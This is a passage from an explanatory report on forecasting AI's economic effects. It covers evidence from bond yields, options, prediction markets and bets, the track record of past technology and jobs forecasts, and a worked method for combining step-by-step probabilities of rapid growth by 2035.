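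In the simplest model, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the annual chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction by 0.098 points. Thirty such releases would have cut expected growth by about 1.5 points, most of the US norm, which is hard to believe. Several other explanations don't require investors to have become gloomier about growth:

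- The gains may go mainly to people who own shares, while the people who buy safe bonds expect to lose income. In Caleb Maresca's model, which Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarises, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero.
- Rich households save more of what they gain. If AI makes them richer, they have more to lend.
- Faster growth would make the US government's debt safer. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron propose this in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, but Andrews and Farboodi find no clear change in the price of insurance against a US default.

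Theory therefore does not settle even the direction of the effect. In Maresca's earlier model, from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), rates rise as households race to build up wealth before AI arrives. A further complication is that yields rose around releases of models that anyone can download, as Daniel Björkegren reports in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025). The study is reasonable evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI, but a poor guide to how much growth they expect from it.

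### Real yields in late 2026

The ten-year U.S. real yield was 2.91 percent on 2 December 2026, up 1.06 percentage points in a year, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). The 30-year real yield passed 3 percent in August, close to its highest since the 2008 financial crisis, according to a Chinese bond market report, 金融界's *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率* (2026). Chinn's *Is It Real?* (2026) shows that most of the rise in ten-year yields since February came from real yields, though Phillips's *Why Treasury yields are ripping higher* (2026) pointed to fear of inflation when the nominal 30-year yield reached its highest level since 2004 in September.

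Higher growth expectations are one possible cause of the rise in interest rates. Another is borrowing. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reports that AI companies and governments are both selling more bonds. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued nearly $220 billion in bonds by mid-August, twice their total for 2025, according to 金融界. The US government's deficit for the year was about $1.9 trillion. Borrowing for data centres raises interest rates whether or not the data centres pay off, so that part of the rise reflects AI companies' expectations and is little evidence of what bond investors expect.

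Expectations about monetary policy also move yields. In October, EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026) reported three estimates of why yields had risen during the year. Two attributed nearly all of the rise to higher expected short-term rates, and the third attributed almost half to the extra return investors want for the risk of holding long bonds. Yields also move a lot for no obvious reason. The ten-year real yield rose by 0.29 percentage points between 6 and 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). That rise is nearly three times the size of the typical fall around an AI release.

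### One yield, many possible beliefs

Even if growth expectations were the only influence on yields, a yield would not show whether investors' beliefs had one peak or two. Suppose they see a 10 percent chance of 30 percent growth for the next ten years and a 90 percent chance of 2 percent growth. With θ of 1, a dollar in ten years is worth 1.02^(−10) = 0.82 of a dollar now if growth is slow, but only 0.07 if it is explosive. The average, before allowing for impatience, is

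0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.07 = 0.75

A dollar in ten years is worth almost exactly the same under a belief in certain 3 percent growth as under an uncertain growth forecast that averages 4.8 percent. Both beliefs therefore give a ten-year real yield of about 4 percent.

An unlikely boom can raise bond yields only by a limited amount, however extreme it is. At worst, a bond's payment is worth nothing in the boom, so a 10 percent chance of one can't lower the bond's price by more than 10 percent. The table shows the most that a chance of explosive growth can add to a normal yield of 3 percent.

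| Chance of explosive growth before the bond matures | Ten-year yield | 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +1.1 points | +0.4 |
| 25% | +3.0 | +1.0 |
| 50% | +7.4 | +2.4 |

Over the past year, the ten-year yield rose about as much as a new 10 percent chance of explosive growth could raise it. A guaranteed extra percentage point of growth would explain the rise equally well, and government borrowing might too. The ten-year yield is evidence against a 50 percent chance of explosive growth starting now, because a yield of 2.91 percent with those odds would imply a yield of about −4 percent without them.

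Thirty-year yields are weaker evidence about later decades than the original argument by Chow and colleagues suggests. A 50 percent chance of explosive growth starting after 2036 would fit today's 30-year yield if the normal yield were about 0.6 percent, and real yields were below that in 2020. Halperin, one of Chow's coauthors, thinks yields are evidence against 30 percent growth soon, but that a rise to 5 percent would be hard to detect in them (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

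Option prices could in principle distinguish the two beliefs in the example. If investors are split between 2 and 30 percent growth, they should expect yields to either settle near 3 percent or rise above 10. An option that pays only if real yields exceed 10 percent in 2031 would be worth something to them but nothing to investors certain of 3 percent growth. Prices for options with many thresholds would show the whole distribution of yields that investors expect.

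Most options on long-term interest rates are on nominal yields, so they would also pay out if inflation soared. Share options are easier to trade but harder to interpret, because faster growth raises both companies' profits and the interest rate that investors use to discount them. Option prices also understate the odds of a boom, because the payout arrives when people are already rich and value extra money less. After five years at the growth rates above, option prices would imply a probability of about 3 percent when the true probability was 10 percent.

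### Prediction markets and forecasting platforms

A prediction market sells contracts that pay a dollar if a stated event happens, so a price of 20 cents suggests a probability of about 20 percent. Exchanges such as Kalshi offer contracts on US growth and unemployment, but most settle within months, when rapid automation and slow diffusion would still produce nearly the same figures. Financial market forecasts are also most precise about the near future. On 4 December, futures prices implied a 92.6 percent chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates by a quarter of a point that month, according to EconoTimes.

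Long-dated contracts attract few traders because they tie up money. Suppose a contract on explosive growth by 2033 costs 20 cents and a trader thinks the true odds are 5 percent. Betting against it costs 80 cents and pays 95 cents on average, a return of 2.5 percent a year over seven years. A ten-year Treasury bond yields 5.07 percent without the risk. Unless the exchange pays interest, betting against the contract beats the bond only if the contract costs more than about 33 cents. Long-shot contracts can therefore stay overpriced for years.

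Metaculus avoids this problem because its users don't stake money, but that also gives them less reason to update their forecasts. On one question, users forecast the year when the world's real GDP will first exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. Andrews and Farboodi counted only 144 participants on that question in June 2026, compared with more than 1,900 on the question about when general AI will arrive. On a third question, whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the forecast has been above 95 percent since late 2023.

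### Moll's bet

In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll bet $40,000 against $10,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill that US real GDP per person would not grow by 15 percent within a year at any time up to the end of 2033. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* sets out the terms. Andrew Ho staked $200,000 on the same terms against $25,000 each from Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen.

The bettors measure growth from the highest quarter recorded at least a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Only humans count as population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. Payments rise with consumer prices. If MacAskill wins, Moll gives the money to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks. Nobody has put money aside, so the bet relies on the bettors' reputations.

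At odds of 4 to 1, MacAskill gains on average if the chance of such growth is above 20 percent, and Moll gains if it is below. Assuming a dollar is worth the same to them in either outcome, the bet therefore shows whether each of them puts the chance above or below 20 percent, but not by how much, since Moll would accept these odds whether he put it at 1 percent or 19.

A dollar probably won't be worth the same in either outcome. If explosive growth made both men rich enough to value an extra dollar half as much, the break-even probability p would satisfy

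p × 40,000 × ½ = (1 − p) × 10,000

which gives p = 33 percent. MacAskill would then need to think explosive growth at least that likely, while Moll could put it at 30 percent and still expect to come out ahead. Adjusting the payments for inflation doesn't help, because the winner values money less from being richer, not from higher prices. The charity clause may help if AI safety work still needs funding during a boom. Someone who expects AI to take their job has the opposite incentive, and might bet on explosive growth as insurance even at poor odds.

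The bet is also a narrow test of rapid automation. Moll would win even if growth were 10 percent a year from now until 2033, which would be extraordinary. In the extreme Anthropic scenario, GDP grows 15.4 percent in 2029, which would fall within the range of 14.5 to 15.5 percent per person that the terms treat as too close to settle the bet from early data.

Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes an older bet between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders that runs until 2043. Barnett can win if either world output or world energy consumption exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30 percent. Including energy makes the result less dependent on how statisticians value new goods, but the later deadline leaves more time for money to lose its importance.

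Winning a bet is worthless if AI kills everyone or makes goods so plentiful that money no longer matters. Andrews and Farboodi show that the relative price of two assets that pay out on the same date does not depend on the chance of such outcomes. The same applies to the two sides of a bet. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that money becomes worthless, a 10 percent chance of explosive growth in which money still matters, and an 80 percent chance of neither. Even traders who valued money equally in the last two cases would price explosive growth at 10/90, or 11 percent, although the combined chance of explosive growth or worthless money was 20 percent.

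## How accurate past forecasts of technology and jobs have been

Most of the forecasts, prices and bets described so far concern future years. The dates of many older forecasts have passed, and a few researchers have scored large numbers of them for accuracy.

### What the scored reviews found

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) checked 435 forecasts made at least ten years ahead, taken from documents published between 1964 and 2000. It counted a forecast as successful if the event happened close enough to the predicted date. The allowed error, early or late, was 30 percent of the time between the forecast and the predicted date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) had already applied the same rule to about 300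 forecasts.

Other reviews used looser tests. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, asked ten US Army scientists whether systems that writers in the 1990s had predicted for 2020 existed anywhere in the world. Albright's *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future* (2002) reviews 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, examined predictions that Americans made in that period.

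| Review | Forecasts scored | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | Predictions from 1890 to 1940 | Fulfilled, or on the way | Under 50% |
| Albright | 100 innovations for 2000 | Happened by 2000 | Under 50%, but about 80% in computing |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300, on technology | Within 30% of the forecast's length | 38–39% up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, on military technology | A working system exists | 76% |
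| Mullins | 435, on six subjects | Within 30% of the forecast's length | 35% |

The highest accuracy rate, 76 percent, comes from Kott and Perconti's review, the only one that tested purely for capability. They ignored whether any army had adopted a system in quantity, because adoption depends on wars and budgets as well as on technology. An economic forecast also requires adoption, so its chance of being right is much lower than 76 percent.

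The accuracy of past forecasts has varied widely by subject. Kott and Perconti's forecasts scored 87 percent on sensing, computing and communication, and 65 percent on weapons, vehicles and armour. In Mullins's sample, forecasts about technology succeeded 37 percent of the time and forecasts about the economy only 18 percent, the lowest of the six subjects. Wise found that predictions of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself. A forecast of AI's effect on growth therefore involves predicting the economy, one of the hardest subjects, as well as the technology, one of the easier ones.

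The reviews disagree about whether forecasts get less accurate the further ahead they look. Fye and colleagues found that accuracy fell steeply after ten years, while Mullins found success rates of 33 to 36 percent at every range. Both studies used the same scoring rule, so it can't explain the difference. The rule does make distant forecasts easier to get right, since it allows a window of 6 years for a ten-year forecast and 18 years for a thirty-year one.

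The forecasting method also seems to matter. In Mullins's sample, forecasts that extended a measured trend succeeded 48 percent of the time, and forecasts by panels of experts 16 percent. However, 60 of the 61 expert forecasts come from a single 1964 RAND study, so the difference may reflect bad luck in that one study. The data also don't show that experts beat random guessing, which would succeed 21 percent of the time. Mullins concludes that every method does, but the statistical test only failed to show that experts did worse. By contrast, Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while trend methods were best at predicting when.

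Both studies report that forecasts were too early about as often as they were too late, but this comparison covers only events that have happened. In Mullins's main analysis, 187 of 423 forecasts had no actual date to compare with the predicted one. Some of these were about quantities or about things staying the same, but many predicted events that had still not happened. Counting those would shift the balance towards forecasts being too early.

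### Forecasts that nobody can score

Luke Muehlhauser commissioned Mullins's study but learned little from it, for reasons he gives in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*. Many old forecasts are too vague to judge. One from 1964 predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether a chess computer would count. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, so a reader can't tell whether a 50 percent success rate is poor or what they expected. Forecasters can easily score well by predicting the obvious, and Muehlhauser isn't convinced that the random-guess benchmark corrects for this.

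Mullins started with 761 forecasts that were clear enough to assess and could verify the outcomes of 435, of which 152 succeeded. The success rate for all 761 could be anywhere from 20 percent, if every unverified forecast failed, to 63 percent, if every one succeeded. None of these reviews measures how often forecasters missed a technology that did arrive, which Kott and Perconti call a profound limitation of their own study.

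Most arguments about forecasting rely on memorable failures or lucky hits instead of systematic scoring. Karnofsky's *The track record of futurists seems fine* tries to avoid this by choosing three science fiction writers who were famous for their stories, then having researchers score the predictions in their non-fiction. Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke got about half right, and Robert Heinlein about 35 percent. Dan Luu scored a different set of futurists and found much lower accuracy, including 3 percent for the physicist Michio Kaku. Measured accuracy evidently depends heavily on which forecasters are chosen and how much benefit of the doubt the scorer gives them.

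The famous cases that follow have the same weakness. They can show how a forecast goes wrong, but not how often that happens.

### Too much, too soon

In the early 1960s, with US unemployment above 5 percent, many prominent Americans expected computers and factory automation to destroy huge numbers of jobs. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Congress held hearings, and a presidential commission produced a multivolume report. Economic growth then picked up, unemployment fell to 3.5 percent, and the issue faded, as Michael Handel recounts in an article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

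The commission attributed most of the unemployment to slow growth in demand, and it expected automation to eliminate particular jobs but not work overall. That forecast held up well, though it is much less famous than the warnings it responded to.

The best-known modern forecast came from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford in 2013. They labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, trained a statistical model on those labels, and used it to rate the automation risk of 702 occupations. About 47 percent of US jobs fell in the high-risk group. Frey and Osborne wrote that these jobs might be automatable over "perhaps a decade or two" (quoted in slides by Handel). They did not estimate how many of these jobs employers would actually automate.

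Critics have usually tested a stronger claim, that 47 percent of jobs would disappear. Handel calculates that an occupation would have to shrink by about 25 percent a decade to lose 47 percent of its jobs in twenty years. Only 15 percent of occupations, which held 9 percent of all jobs, shrank that fast between 1999 and 2018, so 47 percent was far too high as a forecast of job losses.

Frey and Osborne's ratings did slightly better at predicting which occupations would lose jobs. ITIF's *Oops, the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022) reports a correlation of 0.26 between an occupation's risk score and its job losses from 2013 to 2021, so the scores explain about 7 percent of the variation. Employment of insurance underwriters, rated among the most at risk, grew by 16.4 percent.

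The OECD later estimated risk from the tasks people do in each job and put 14 percent of jobs at high risk on average, and 10 percent in the United States, according to Raphaela Hyee. Georgieff and Milanez (2021), in *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation*, followed 38 occupations in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Employment grew by 6 percent in high-risk jobs and 18 percent in low-risk ones. Such ratings may therefore help rank occupations, even though every country in the study gained jobs overall.

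Frey and Osborne's twenty-year forecast period is not over, and some of the occupations they rated at high risk have shrunk. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) find that employment in one large example, retail sales, fell by 25 percent over the previous decade, probably because of technology.

In the same 2013 paper, Frey and Osborne underestimated AI by treating creative and social intelligence as obstacles to automation that would protect many jobs. Language models have since made rapid progress on both. Fortune (2023) reported that Frey and Osborne were asking whether they had underestimated automation's near-term effects.

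Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that AI would read images better than they could within five years. His prediction came true early for some narrow tasks, such as spotting pneumonia on X-rays. But a doctor who started training in radiology that year would have finished in about 2021, and demand for radiologists is now at a record high. Hinton's advice assumed that reading images was nearly all of a radiologist's job, but it is only one part. He has since said that he was talking only about image analysis and got the timing wrong.

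Carmakers and technology companies made similar errors with driverless cars. In 2016 Ford promised a fully autonomous car for ride services by 2021, and Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer expected autonomous cars to provide most of the company's rides within five years. Elon Musk predicted in 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Even Waymo did not open its driverless service to the public until October 2020, and then only near Phoenix. These forecasters all had a financial interest in the technology, so their errors may not be typical of independent forecasters.

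### Official forecasts of jobs and productivity

Government forecasters have no product to promote and publish on a fixed schedule, so their forecasts are a fairer sample. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment in every occupation ten years ahead. Handel compares its projections for 2008 to 2018 with actual employment in 27 occupations that writers on automation often call vulnerable.

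| Occupation | Projected change, 2008–18 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | +22.2% | +49.4% |
| Customer service representatives | +17.7% | +32.0% |
| Freight and stock labourers | −0.8% | +27.5% |
| Heavy truck drivers | +12.9% | +8.9% |
| Computer programmers | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| Telemarketers | −11.1% | −50.9% |
| All 27 occupations | +7.8% | +7.5% |

The projection for the whole group was almost exactly right because errors in both directions cancelled out, but the median error for a single occupation was about 13 percentage points. A forecaster can therefore have a good record on total employment and still give poor advice to a translator or a telemarketer. Some large changes also partly reflect how statisticians classify jobs. The number of "computer programmers" fell sharply while, as Deming and colleagues show, software and computer-related employment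 as a whole grew strongly.

Productivity forecasts have been worst at turning points. In the mid-1990s, US government forecasters assumed that labour productivity would keep growing at roughly its post-1973 pace of 1 to 1.5 percent a year. From 1996 to 2004 it grew by nearly 3 percent a year, as firms invested heavily in computers and learned to use them. Forecasters did not raise their projections until around the end of the decade, and they were late again in adjusting when growth fell back to about 1.5 percent after 2004. By 2014 the Congressional Budget Office had cut its projection of the economy's potential output in 2017 by about 7 percent from its 2007 figure, partly because productivity had begun to slow before the 2008 recession.

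Noisy data helps explain these delays. A change of 1.5 points takes about 11 quarters to detect at the noise level assumed earlier for quarterly productivity data. Official forecasters also mostly extend recent trends, which works well until the trend changes. Rapid automation would be such a change, so their forecasts of steady growth are weak evidence against it.

The 1990s also show that forecasters sometimes expect too little of technology. For two decades computers had delivered less than economists expected, and the gains arrived just as official forecasts had stopped allowing for them.

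### Too little, too late

The clearest evidence of forecasters underestimating AI comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered its questions about threats to humanity and progress in related technologies. In 2025 the organisers scored the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group had given to the AI outcomes that occurred.

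| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, experts gave these four results about two and a half times the probability that superforecasters did. Better language models drove all four, so the results are far from independent and amount to one large surprise, or perhaps two. If they were independent, the combined results would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. Across all the scored questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

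The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the trend rule either. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities, which such rules predict well. The institute found no link between short-run accuracy and people's views of long-run risks, so nobody can yet use the results to decide whose forecasts for 2050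 to trust.

Even extending past trends has recently produced forecasts of AI that were too low. When METR introduced its measure of how long a task AI can complete, in March 2025, that length had been doubling about every seven months for six years. Starting from about an hour, it would have reached roughly 7 hours by November 2026 at that pace. Public models now reach up to 27 hours. Extending the faster pace of 2024, a doubling about every four months, would have given a much closer forecast of 32 hours. METR has since changed its set of tasks, so the comparison is rough.

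AI researchers have also revised their forecasts. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date by which they expected machines to outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between one large survey and the next. The new date could be as wrong as the old one. But forecasters who had already taken account of everything they knew should revise their dates earlier about as often as later, whereas RAND finds that expert surveys, prediction markets and computing-based models have all moved earlier.

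Forecasts from 2025 about work are harder to score. In March 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. That was too early for most firms. Even at Google DeepMind, people were still involved in most code changes in October 2026. Karger and colleagues note that Amodei has also suggested AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years. Unemployment is now 4.0 percent, and the deadline is 2030. Few forecasts of AI's economic effects have come due, which Sarma and colleagues call a basic weakness of the field.

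### Capability underestimated, deployment overestimated?

Many people conclude from these cases that forecasters have lately underestimated what AI can do and overestimated how soon it will change the economy. The evidence that they underestimated AI comes mainly from language models between 2022 and 2026. Earlier forecasters, including Simon, often overestimated what AI could do. Forecasts about driverless cars were also mainly wrong about capability, since Waymo spent most of its first 11 years making its cars safe enough, though these cars are usually cited as an example of slow deployment.

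The second half relies on well-known failures and on forecasts by inventors and company heads. Kott and Perconti cite a less selective source, a project called TechCast, which forecasts when technologies will reach 30 percent adoption in industrial countries. Its forecasts ten years ahead were typically off by only one to three years. Experts seem to have judged the outcomes as well as made the forecasts, so the true errors may be larger, but this is still far from a record of constant over-optimism.

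AI has spread faster than some forecasters expected. The economists in the 2026 survey predicted that it would assist with about 10 percent of US work hours in 2030, a level it may already be reaching. Forecasts that machines would replace everyone in an occupation, such as radiologists or taxi drivers, have failed most consistently. Forecasters seem to overestimate how soon a technology will do a job without people, but they don't clearly overestimate how soon people will use it.

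The tournament comes closest to a fair comparison because the same forecasters underestimated AI and overestimated carbon capture and green hydrogen. However, this compares software with heavy equipment, and none of the scored AI questions covered how much people would use the systems.

AI agents that can act on their own may do part of the reorganising that held up earlier technologies, in which case past delays would overstate how long agents will take to spread. Handel's article gives a reason to be cautious about this argument, because writers in each wave of automation have argued that the new machines were fundamentally different from the last ones.

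Driverless cars are the closest precedent for AI agents because they also act without supervision, and their history suggests that autonomy can slow deployment. An assistant that is right 99 percent of the time is useful to someone who checks its work, but an agent with the same accuracy on each step will finish a 100-step job without a mistake only 37 percent of the time, unless it can catch its own errors. A mistake in a spreadsheet is rarely fatal and often easy to undo, so office agents should need less proof of safety than cars did. Because of this important difference, and because it is only one case, the precedent is weak evidence of how quickly office agents will be deployed.

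### Adjusting a forecast

Forecasters can still use this record to correct their own numbers, starting with the width of their ranges. In Mullins's sample, 35 percent of outcomes fell within 30 percent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. If errors followed a bell curve, their standard deviation would be about 66 percent of that length, and a range with an 80 percent chance of being right would extend 85 percent either way. For an event expected in ten years, the range would run from about 18 months to more than 18 years from now. The later end should be later still, because many predicted events never happened. For productivity, the errors of the 1990s and 2000s suggest allowing at least 1.5 percentage points a year on either side of the trend, before considering AI.

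Capability and deployment dates need separate corrections, and the size of each should depend on how much evidence there is. One simple method multiplies the average past error by

n / (n + k)

where n is the number of truly independent past cases and k is the number it would take for the record to count as much as the forecaster's own judgement. The smaller n is, the smaller the correction.

Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2026 expects AI to be able to do a certain job in six years, and expects employers to take another four years to hand most of it over. Suppose also that recent AI capabilities arrived in half the predicted time, that past handovers took twice as long as predicted, and that k is 2. If the benchmark results and the METR trend count as two cases, the correction cuts the capability estimate by half of 50 percent, from six years to 4.5. Four independent cases of slow handover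 would raise the handover estimate by two-thirds of 100 percent, from four years to 6.7. If only driverless cars are similar enough to count, the handover estimate rises by a third, to 5.3 years.

The corrections change the total from ten years to between 9.8 and 11.2 years, so the date when AI takes over most of the work barely changes. But the period in which AI can do the work and people still do most of it grows from four years to between five and seven. Correcting only the capability date would shorten the total by a year and a half, and correcting only for slow deployment would lengthen it by up to 2.7 years.

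## How to turn the evidence into probabilities

Economic models, adoption histories, surveys and market prices each inform a different part of the forecast. To combine them, a forecaster can split the question into steps, estimate the probability of each step, and calculate an overall probability with arithmetic that others can check.

### The procedure

1. Fix the outcome, the threshold and the date, using figures that a statistical agency publishes.
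2. Divide the path to that outcome into capability, deployment and economic effect.
3. Give each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened.
4. Multiply the probabilities along each path to get the probability of each branch.
5. Attach a distribution of outcomes to every branch, including those in which AI disappoints.
6. Add up the chance of crossing the threshold across all the branches.

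In the best-known use of this method, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) estimated the probability of explosive growth, meaning world output growing by more than 30 percent a year, before 2100. He assigned a probability of more than 30 percent to sufficiently advanced AI arriving in time, and more than one-third to explosive growth if it did. Multiplying these minimums gives a probability of at least 10 percent, and his own estimate was about 30 percent. He added almost nothing for explosive growth without such AI, because he leaned towards growth slowing in that case.

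Before multiplying probabilities, a forecaster should check what each published one already includes. Ajeya Cotra gave "transformative AI" about an 80 percent chance by 2100, but she defined it as AI that makes the world economy grow by 20 to 30 percent a year. Her estimate therefore already includes the chance that AI causes explosive growth, and multiplying it by that chance would count it twice.

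A forecast's date matters just as much. Davidson was somewhat sceptical of explosive growth within two decades, because no sector of the economy was growing at near 30 percent. We can therefore infer little about 2035 from his estimate for 2100.

### A worked example for 2035

Suppose the question is whether US GDP growth will average more than 6 percent a year from 2031 to 2035. This is the growth test for rapid automation, moved one year earlier. The three steps are:

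- **Capability:** by the end of 2031, AI can do at least half of all office and professional work at a cost and reliability comparable to a person's.
- **Deployment:** by the end of 2035, AI does at least a quarter of all work, by wage bill.
- **Economic effect:** bottlenecks are weak, so growth is likely to be nearer 10 percent than 4.

The probabilities below are illustrations, not estimates. The deployment probabilities are close to the 12, 32 and 59 percent that the earlier adoption curves gave under different assumptions.

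| Input | Sceptical | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability arrives in time | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Fast deployment, given capability | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Weak bottlenecks, given both | 20% | 40% | 70% |

These inputs produce four branches. Each has a bell curve for average growth, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

| Branch | Growth | Sceptical | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
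| Capability does not arrive | 2% ± 1.4 | 70% | 40% | 10% |
| Capability, slow deployment | 2.5% ± 1.4 | 27% | 42% | 36% |
| Fast deployment, strong bottlenecks | 4% ± 1.5 | 2.4% | 10.8% | 16.2% |
| Fast deployment, weak bottlenecks | 10% ± 4 | 0.6% | 7.2% | 37.8% |
| **Chance of growth above 6%** | | **1.0%** | **7.4%** | **33.5%** |
| Chance of growth from 4 to 6% | | 9.9% | 13.8% | 15.7% |
| Chance of growth below 4% | | 89.0% | 78.9% | 50.7% |
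| Mean growth | | 2.2% | 3.0% | 5.5% |

Under these curves, growth exceeds 6 percent with a probability of 0.2, 0.6, 9.1 and 84.1 percent in the four branches. The middle forecast is therefore

0.40 × 0.002 + 0.42 × 0.006 + 0.108 × 0.091 + 0.072 × 0.841 = 7.4 percent.

The high forecast has a small second peak at about 10 percent growth. In the middle forecast, the boom appears only as a long, nearly flat tail. Two people can therefore agree on the range of outcomes within each branch and still disagree about whether the overall forecast has two peaks, if they weight the branches differently.

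To see which input matters most, the table below starts from the middle forecast and changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Result with the sceptical value | Result with the high value |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.8% | 11.0% |
| Deployment | 2.8% | 14.3% |
| Economic effect | 4.7% | 11.4% |

The deployment estimate changes the final probability most, because the steps are multiplied together and deployment's high value is six times its sceptical one. Capability has the widest gap in percentage points, at 60, but its high value is only three times its sceptical one. A forecaster with limited time should usually spend it on the step whose plausible values differ by the largest factor.

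The sceptic's 1.0 percent is sensitive to the width of the curves for the first two branches. Nearly a third of it comes from those branches, in which AI does little and growth is high for some other reason. Widening the two curves from 1.4 to 2 points, to allow for larger past errors, raises the sceptic's estimate to 3.4 percent.

A full forecast of rapid automation would also attach a distribution for participation to each branch, and count the cases that pass either test.

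### Linked steps and missing routes

A common error is to give each step its overall probability instead of its probability given the earlier steps. Suppose AI agents are equally likely to turn out good or bad at reorganising firms. The three steps have probabilities of 90, 55 and 70 percent if the agents are good at it, and 30, 5 and 10 percent if they are bad.

The averages are 60, 30 and 40 percent, the same as the middle inputs, and multiplying them gives 7.2 percent. But the right answer is

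½ × (0.9 × 0.55 × 0.7) + ½ × (0.3 × 0.05 × 0.1) = 17.4 percent.

If the capability arrives, the odds that agents are good rise from even to three to one. The chance of fast deployment given capability is therefore 42.5 percent instead of 30. If fast deployment also happens, the chance of a large economic effect is 68 percent instead of 40. Dependence between the steps can also lower the probability that all of them happen, for example if governments restrict the most capable systems most tightly.

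Adding steps to a forecast can make almost any outcome look unlikely. Three steps at 80 percent each give 51 percent, while eight give 17 percent. More steps are harmless if each one is necessary and its probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Late steps should then often have probabilities close to 100 percent, because conditions are unusually favourable to the seventh step if the first six have happened.

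Moll and Imas set five conditions for double-digit growth but do not assign them probabilities. If each had a probability of 60 percent, the product would be 8 percent. Epoch AI disputes that the last condition, explosive progress in technology, is necessary, and without it the product would be 13 percent. Forecasters who list conditions should check, for each one, whether the outcome could still happen without it.

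Each separate way an outcome could happen adds to its total probability. If broad automation has a 7 percent chance of producing growth above 6 percent, and a surge in AI-driven research has an independent 3 percent chance of doing so without broad automation, the combined chance is 1 − 0.93 × 0.97, or about 9.8 percent.

### Asking questions that can reveal a second peak

A survey that collects only 10th, 50th and 90th percentile forecasts, as the economists' survey did, can miss an outcome with less than a 10 percent chance.

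Davidson ran into this problem when he looked for expert views on growth to 2100. In the most recent large survey he could find, every expert was 90 percent confident that average growth per person would stay below 5 percent. The survey did not ask how likely they thought explosive growth was, and Davidson notes that their answers are strictly compatible with a 9 percent chance of it. He thinks they probably did not believe the chance was that high, since bell curves fit their answers well and would put it far below 1 percent.

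The middle forecast for 2035 has the same problem. Its three percentiles are about 0.6, 2.6 and 5.3 percent. The forecast puts the chance of growth above 10 percent at 3.6 percent, but a bell curve fitted to those percentiles puts it at less than one in 20,000.

Asking for the probability of each range avoids this. Consider again the economist who sees an 8 percent chance of growth around 12 percent and otherwise expects about 2.2 percent. The economist's answers would be:

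| Average growth | Probability |
|---|---|
| Below 3% | 72.5% |
| 3 to 6% | 19.7% |
| 6 to 9% | 1.1% |
| 9 to 12% | 2.7% |
| 12 to 15% | 2.7% |
| Above 15% | 1.3% |

The dip between 6 and 9 percent shows the second peak, which would not have been visible from the three percentiles. For this comparison, the ranges have to be the same width and narrow enough to show the dip.

People tend to give every range on a survey form some probability, so a survey with many high growth ranges will produce higher odds of a boom than a survey with few. To check for this effect, a survey can give half the respondents different ranges, or ask everyone directly for the chance of growth above 10 percent and compare the answers with those from the ranges.

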